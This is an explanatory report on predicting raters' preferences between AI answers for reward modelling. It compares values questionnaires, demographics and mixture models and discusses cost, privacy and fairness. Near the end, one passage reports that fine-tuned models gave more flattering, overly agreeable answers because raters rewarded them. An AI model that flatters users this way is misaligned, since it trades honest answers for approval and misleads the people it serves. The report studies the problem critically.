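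In a separate survey, the same team showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India answers selected to differ in values. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers. For most prompts, two answers expressed opposite ends of one Inglehart-Welzel dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The team scored secular-rational or self-expression answers as 1, balanced answers as 0.5 and the opposite answers as 0, and averaged each person's choices, excluding any default answers.

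People within each of the five countries differed widely, but the countries looked much alike. Country would be a poor basis for preference types for everyday prompts like these, even though the two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey.

Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned these dimensions, or seven for each dimension if the team split them evenly. Over seven prompts, people who picked at random among the three scored answers would have scores averaging 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If all 15,000 people had picked at random, around one in twenty would have scored below about 0.2 or above about 0.8 (calculated for this report). The paper reports a single hump centred near the balanced answers, which random choices would also produce. Preference types require stable differences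 between people, and the team could test for these by checking whether people's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

The survey also doesn't compare measured values with demographics, because the value scores come from participants' choices. A participant counts as traditional if they picked traditional answers. The Community Alignment dataset doesn't include a scale of its raters' attitudes or values either.

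### Studies with values and choices from the same people

PRISM records a great deal about its participants' values, but not on a standard scale. Before seeing any AI answers, participants wrote a description of their personal values and a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, and gave their demographics. Ghate, Liu and colleagues point out in *EVALUESTEER* (2025) that PRISM does not specify people's values or style preferences in a way that lets researchers isolate which of them explain a choice.

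Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each returning participant's demographics, written statements and conversations with the four models, and asked it to rank the models as that person would. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own scores and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. However, GPT-4o could have beaten guessing without any profile by favouring the long, specific and agreeable answers that most people liked. Separate runs with no profile, with only the statements and with only the demographics would show what each type of information contributed.

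The team also tried putting information about participants into a model's instructions. Participants gave an average score of 52 out of 100 to a model given only their demographics, and 59 to one also given a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. The summary includes past choices, so the gap doesn't show that stated values help. As a group, the instructed models did worse than a generic model with no information about participants, largely because they wrote shorter answers.

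Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and Britain complete the 21-item version of Schwartz's standard values questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. One was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, which pits benevolence against achievement. Three chatbot advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

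| Advisor | Recommends the option the person's values favour | Appeals to the value the person ranks higher | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | Yes | No | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | No | Yes | 40% |

The fully aligned advisor received slightly less than a third of the choices, though it should have won easily if people chose the answer that best fits their questionnaire scores. Participants picked one of the two advisors that recommended their "own" option 60% of the time, and one of the two that appealed to their higher-ranked value 71% of the time. Random picks would give 67% in both cases, so a developer would have gained very little by using the questionnaire to predict these choices.

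This result may not generalize. People who ask for advice may want to hear the case against what they already plan to do, and the preference for the reason-aligned advisor disappeared when participants considered using the advisors for practical tasks. The questionnaire also had only 21 items for ten values, so it probably got the order of two values wrong for some participants. Park and colleagues set out to compare advisors, so they used the values to construct the answers, not to predict the choices.

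Yao and colleagues gave questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They also asked participants which values should take priority in concrete situations, such as those involving family or work, and how they would respond. The questionnaire profiles only weakly reflected these priorities, and the same person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. The dataset, Re³Culture, records people's own responses instead of choices between AI answers, but it suggests the same difficulty as the dilemmas, which is that people apply a general value differently from one situation to the next.

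None of these studies tests whether a values questionnaire predicts people's choices between AI answers better than demographics do.

### Matching a profile is not predicting a choice

One study does report a large advantage for values over demographics. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used answers from 959 Americans to a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures 19 values. They selected 152 very different profiles and had a small Llama model answer requests for advice as if each of these people had asked. The requests came from a set of 1,501 scenarios they had generated to make values conflict.

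Since a scenario involves only some of the 19 values, they chose which ones to mention with a simple product:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Here u is how far the person's score on value v is above or below their average across values, and r is the value's relevance to the scenario, which a language model rates as 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose someone scores 1.2 above their average on tradition and 0.4 above it on achievement. In a scenario where achievement is central and tradition is partly relevant, the product of u and r is 0.6 for tradition and 0.4 for achievement. The two values with the highest products go into the prompt, along with up to two relevant values that the person ranks low.

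Another language model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's questionnaire scores, along with a 1-to-5 score for how well the answer's reasoning supports its advice.

| Information given to the model | Match with the person's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 | 3.95 |
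| All 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values only | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, with fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic prompts made almost no difference to the match between the model's answers and people's questionnaire profiles, while prompts containing the relevant values nearly tripled it. But the value prompts included part of the profile being matched, whereas a demographic prompt could help only if the model could infer someone's values from their age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The result shows that the model can follow a description of values and that it couldn't work one out from demographics. It doesn't show which answer the 959 people would have chosen, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that predicting users' choices was not their goal.

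The scoring also favours the prompts with relevant values, because the same relevance ratings determine which values go into the prompt and which count towards the match. Human readers noticed a much smaller change, with 51 people rating the targeted values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than in answers with no personalization. The dilemma study is another reason for caution, because its participants did not favour the advisor that matched their values most closely.

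Ghate and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way. They built 18 value profiles from World Values Survey answers, combined them with style preferences, and generated pairs of answers to prompts from PRISM. They counted the answer that fitted the profile as correct, so no real user made any of the choices. The best models were right less than 75% of the time when given a full profile, with about 200 statements on values, and over 99% of the time when given only the relevant parts. The 99% is partly due to the design, because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly with the relevant parts. Even so, both studies suggest that a developer who collects a long questionnaire should show the model only the answers relevant to the request.

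### A mixture of reward functions

To use any description of raters for preference types, a developer needs a model that connects it to their choices. A mixture model does this in two parts. One part is how each type judges answers, and the other is how likely a given rater is to belong to each type:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sum_k \pi_k(q)\, \sigma\big(r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that the rater prefers answer a to answer b. On the right, r_k is the reward function of type k, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the standard reward model. The variable q is what the developer knows about the rater, such as demographics or questionnaire answers. The type weight π_k(q) is the probability that a rater with those characteristics belongs to type k, and the weights add up to 1.

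Imagine two types of equal size. For a certain prompt, the first type values a blunt answer 2 points more than a cautious one, and the second values it 2 points less. People of the first type therefore choose the blunt answer with probability σ(2), or 0.88, and people of the second type with probability σ(−2), or 0.12. If a rater's demographics give type weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the prediction is

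$$0.55 \times 0.88 + 0.45 \times 0.12 \approx 0.54$$

If a questionnaire gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the prediction is 0.77. The table also gives the average loss in nats, assuming the weights are accurate, meaning that 85% of the people who get a weight of 0.85 for a type belong to that type.

| What the developer knows | Weight on the likelier type | Chance of that type's favoured answer | Average loss |
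|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Demographics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.690 |
| Questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.543 |
| The rater's type | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.365 |

The demographics provide 0.003 nats of usable information, and the questionnaire provides 0.150. The first figure is realistic because all 18 rater variables provided the same amount on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. The second is invented, and no study has shown that a values questionnaire can identify preference types this well.

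A rater's past choices can enter the model too. If aₜ is the answer that the rater chose in comparison t and bₜ is the one they rejected, then

$$P(\text{type } k \mid q, \text{choices}) \propto \pi_k(q) \prod_t \sigma\big(r_k(a_t) - r_k(b_t)\big)$$

In the example, seeing a rater choose the blunt answer once multiplies the odds that they belong to the first type by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, this gives a weight of 0.88, which is higher than the questionnaire's 0.85. If the questionnaire also pointed to the first type, the weight would rise to 0.98.

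But this works only because the two types judge the answers so differently. If the rewards differed by 0.5 points in each direction instead of 2, one choice would multiply the odds by only 1.65, and the developer would need roughly 15 choices to match the questionnaire. The developer learns nothing about a rater's type from a choice between two answers that both types judge alike. Writing answers that differ in values, as the Community Alignment team did, may therefore help identify preference types as much as asking people about their values.

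The developer has to estimate the types from many raters. A common method starts with a rough reward function for each type, estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type, refits every reward function with the raters weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Each round also refits the type weights as a function of q. The method must treat all of a rater's choices as coming from one type, because otherwise the model could not distinguish two groups with firm, opposing preferences from one group of indifferent people.

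In this design, the questionnaire helps predict the types but does not define them. If the answers are unrelated to people's choices, the fitted weights become nearly the same for everyone, and little is lost except the effort of collecting the answers. A developer who first sorted people by their questionnaire scores, as with the moral clusters in D3CODE, would still have separate groups even if the scores were unrelated to people's choices.

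The benefit of sorting people at all may also be small. In the PRISM follow-up, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices scored 4.33 points higher than the generic model on a 100-point scale, and a version that also learned from each person's own choices scored 5.78 points higher than the generic model. Tailoring to individuals added only about a quarter of the total gain. However, each rater had few conversations, and the answers they chose between expressed similar values, so the gain from types could be larger with better data.

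### Four ways to place a new rater

| Design | What a new rater has to provide | Evidence on predicting new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | A few facts about background | Almost no help with toxicity ratings of individual raters |
| Values questionnaire | About 20 to 60 answers | Not yet compared with demographics for choices between AI answers |
| Types learned from ratings alone | Several ratings or choices | Kept 23% to 93% of the information in past judgments with eight groups, depending on the dataset |
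| Questionnaire or demographics, then ratings | Both | Adding demographics to profiles clearly helped on two opinion surveys, but not on toxicity |

The first two designs work before a rater has judged anything, so they can also show that a panel is missing a type. People who don't take part may have different values from those who do. In the study of chatbot advisors, the third of participants with the strongest priorities on the questionnaire declined to let any advisor draft a message 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. If such people also avoid rating AI answers, types learned from ratings alone will underrepresent them.

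A developer can use existing surveys to balance a panel on values, because they can supply population shares that a census lacks. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents into four groups and found that 41% held traditional and survival values, while 13% held traditional and self-expression values. These shares pool respondents from many countries, so the developer would need to recalculate them for the population it serves and check that the groups prefer different AI answers.

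#### Length and cost

In *Tailored to you*, a trial of personalized chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave participants an intake survey with psychological scales and questions about demographics, life events and hobbies. The survey took a median of 26 minutes, which comes to about $8.70 per person at the participants' pay of $20 an hour. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Community Alignment's raters received, the same survey would cost $12 to $39 per person, or at least $43,000 for all 3,603 raters.

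A values questionnaire alone is much shorter. In the study of chatbot advisors, the median participant took 21 minutes to complete the 21-item questionnaire, read eight dilemmas and make 25 choices. At ten seconds per item, the 57-item version would take nine and a half minutes. A rater who needs a minute per comparison could make nine or ten comparisons in that time.

In the example with two types, ten comparisons would be more useful than the questionnaire if the two types answered them very differently, but less useful if the types differed by only half a point. The comparisons also help to fit the reward functions, which questionnaire answers cannot do. The questionnaire is the better choice if its results stay useful for years and across many topics, or if the developer needs to assign people to types before they have used the product. One-item scales would be cheaper but noisier.

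#### Honesty

People can shape their answers to look good, and they have more reason to do so if the answers decide whether they get paid work. Akbulut and colleagues presented their intake survey as an eligibility check and paid everyone who took it, but someone hoping to join the five-day study might still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Questions about racial attitudes are especially vulnerable to this, as Fazio and colleagues found with the Modern Racism Scale.

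Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared each value with the person's own average. This corrects for a habit of giving high scores to everything, but not for a wish to seem kind. It is harder for raters to make themselves look good by choosing between AI answers, because they may not know what their choices reveal. But a rater who suspects that someone is checking can still pick the respectable answer.

Language models can infer values from what people have said, which avoids a questionnaire but introduces other errors. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared a chart of their values from Schwartz's questionnaire with one that a language model had inferred from their conversations with a chatbot. Without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. One man had rated the importance of national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because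 the subject had never come up. Participants recognizing themselves in a chart doesn't prove that it would predict their judgments, but inferring a value from the absence of a topic would be a problem for preference types that concern topics people rarely discuss.

#### Use in several countries

A questionnaire score may relate to judgments differently across countries, as care scores did in the 21-country study of offensiveness. Letting each score's effect vary by country would fix this, but estimating those effects requires enough raters in each country. Yao and colleagues also found that communities differ in which situations they think reveal their values, so comparisons that separate types well in Japan might not do so in Singapore.

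Demographic categories don't transfer easily between countries either. Yao and colleagues looked for variety across geographic regions in China but across ethnic groups in Singapore. They decided whether someone belonged to a culture by combining nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and the person's own sense of identity. The United States was the only country where the 15,000-person survey matched its sample on race.

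#### Privacy

Both kinds of data can expose people to harm, but beliefs are usually easier to hide than age or race, and a questionnaire makes them explicit. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat value profiles as sensitive personal data that should be used only with informed, revocable consent. They could not release the raw profiles because of the terms under which participants supplied them. They also warn that an answer tailored to someone's values is likely to persuade that person more, so a company or campaign could use the same profile to manipulate them.

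Participants in the PRISM follow-up found methods in which they state preferences or rate answers more acceptable (74.2 out of 100) than methods that infer what they want from other data (52.5). Psychological characteristics were among the least acceptable sources of data. People answer a values questionnaire knowingly, as in the first kind of method, but the developer then uses what they said about tradition or power to guess which answer about a holiday they would like, as in the second.

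Sorensen and colleagues suggest that grouping people could ease concerns about inferring a value profile for each person. With two types, a developer could store each person's type as a single number and delete their questionnaire answers. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but a type can still reveal someone's beliefs, as would membership in the conservative group on OpinionQA.

### Whose preferences should get a reward function

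Even if a questionnaire predicted choices no better than demographics, some people would prefer it on principle. People mostly do not choose their race, age or country of birth, and an assistant that changes its advice because a user is a 60-year-old Black woman treats her as an example of a group. If it relies on a description of her values instead, she can read it, say whether she stands by it, and revise it. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% edited it when given the chance.

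However, the distinction is less sharp than this suggests. People acquire many of their values from their upbringing, and some regard their religion or ethnicity as more important to who they are than any questionnaire score. Yao and colleagues argue that appropriate behaviour in social situations depends on relationships and community expectations as well as individual preferences. A user who asks how to refuse a gift from a parent-in-law may need advice that fits local customs, whatever their own values are.

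Developers also need demographic data to detect unequal treatment. Suppose an assistant satisfies 90% of people of one type and 70% of people of another. If the second type makes up 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another, the assistant will satisfy 74% of the first group and 86% of the second. A developer who had recorded only types would not see this 12-point gap between ethnic groups. Within a single type, the assistant might also serve speakers of African American English worse because it misunderstands them. The type weights would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't stem from people's values.

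A developer can use demographics to check satisfaction in each group without using them to personalize answers. It could leave them out of q and assign types by questionnaire and choices. This meets much of the objection to stereotyping, but it is harder to defend on privacy grounds because it requires collecting two kinds of sensitive data, questionnaire answers and demographics.

The hardest beliefs to handle are those that predict judgments well but that developers have good reason not to cater to. Racist beliefs, for instance, predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than gender or race did. A mixture model trained only to predict ratings of such posts would probably find a type of rater who tolerates them and fit a reward function to that type. Schwartz's framework treats values as descriptions of what motivates people, with none inherently good or bad, but this neutrality is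 much harder to accept for racial resentment than for tradition or achievement.

It helps to separate the weights used for prediction from the weights used to train an assistant. A developer who trains one assistant for everybody might combine the types like this:

$$R(a) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(a)$$

The type weights π are estimates of how likely a rater is to belong to each type, and they can be right or wrong. The weights w are decisions about how much each type's preferences should count. A developer can fit a separate reward function for people who tolerate racist posts, which keeps their ratings from distorting the reward functions of the other types. The developer can then give that function a weight of zero for questions about race. Setting w equal to each type's share of the population is also a moral decision, even if it looks neutral.

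The same reasoning applies to less extreme preferences. Participants in the PRISM follow-up gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them or agreed with them too readily, and the fine-tuned models gave more such answers. A type made up of people who enjoy flattery might be easy to predict, but Kirk and colleagues worry about how rewarding flattery affects people in the long run.

Some people object to giving developers this power, since a company that can set a type's weight to zero can silence opinions it merely dislikes, and users will rarely know. Measurement makes the problem worse, because conservatives tend to score higher on the racist beliefs scale. Excluding everyone above a certain score would remove many conservatives from the panel, including some who oppose particular racial policies without being hostile to anyone. It would also discard their judgments on swearing, medical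 advice and everything else the assistant does.

Excluding particular judgments is therefore easier to justify than excluding people. A developer could set the same minimum standard for all types, such as never endorsing contempt for an ethnic group, and let the reward functions differ only in how they score answers that meet it. Someone with survival values could then get travel advice that prioritizes safety and cost, without the hostility to outsiders that the World Values Survey associates with those values. People would still disagree about where to set the standard, and more accurate predictions would not resolve that disagreement.
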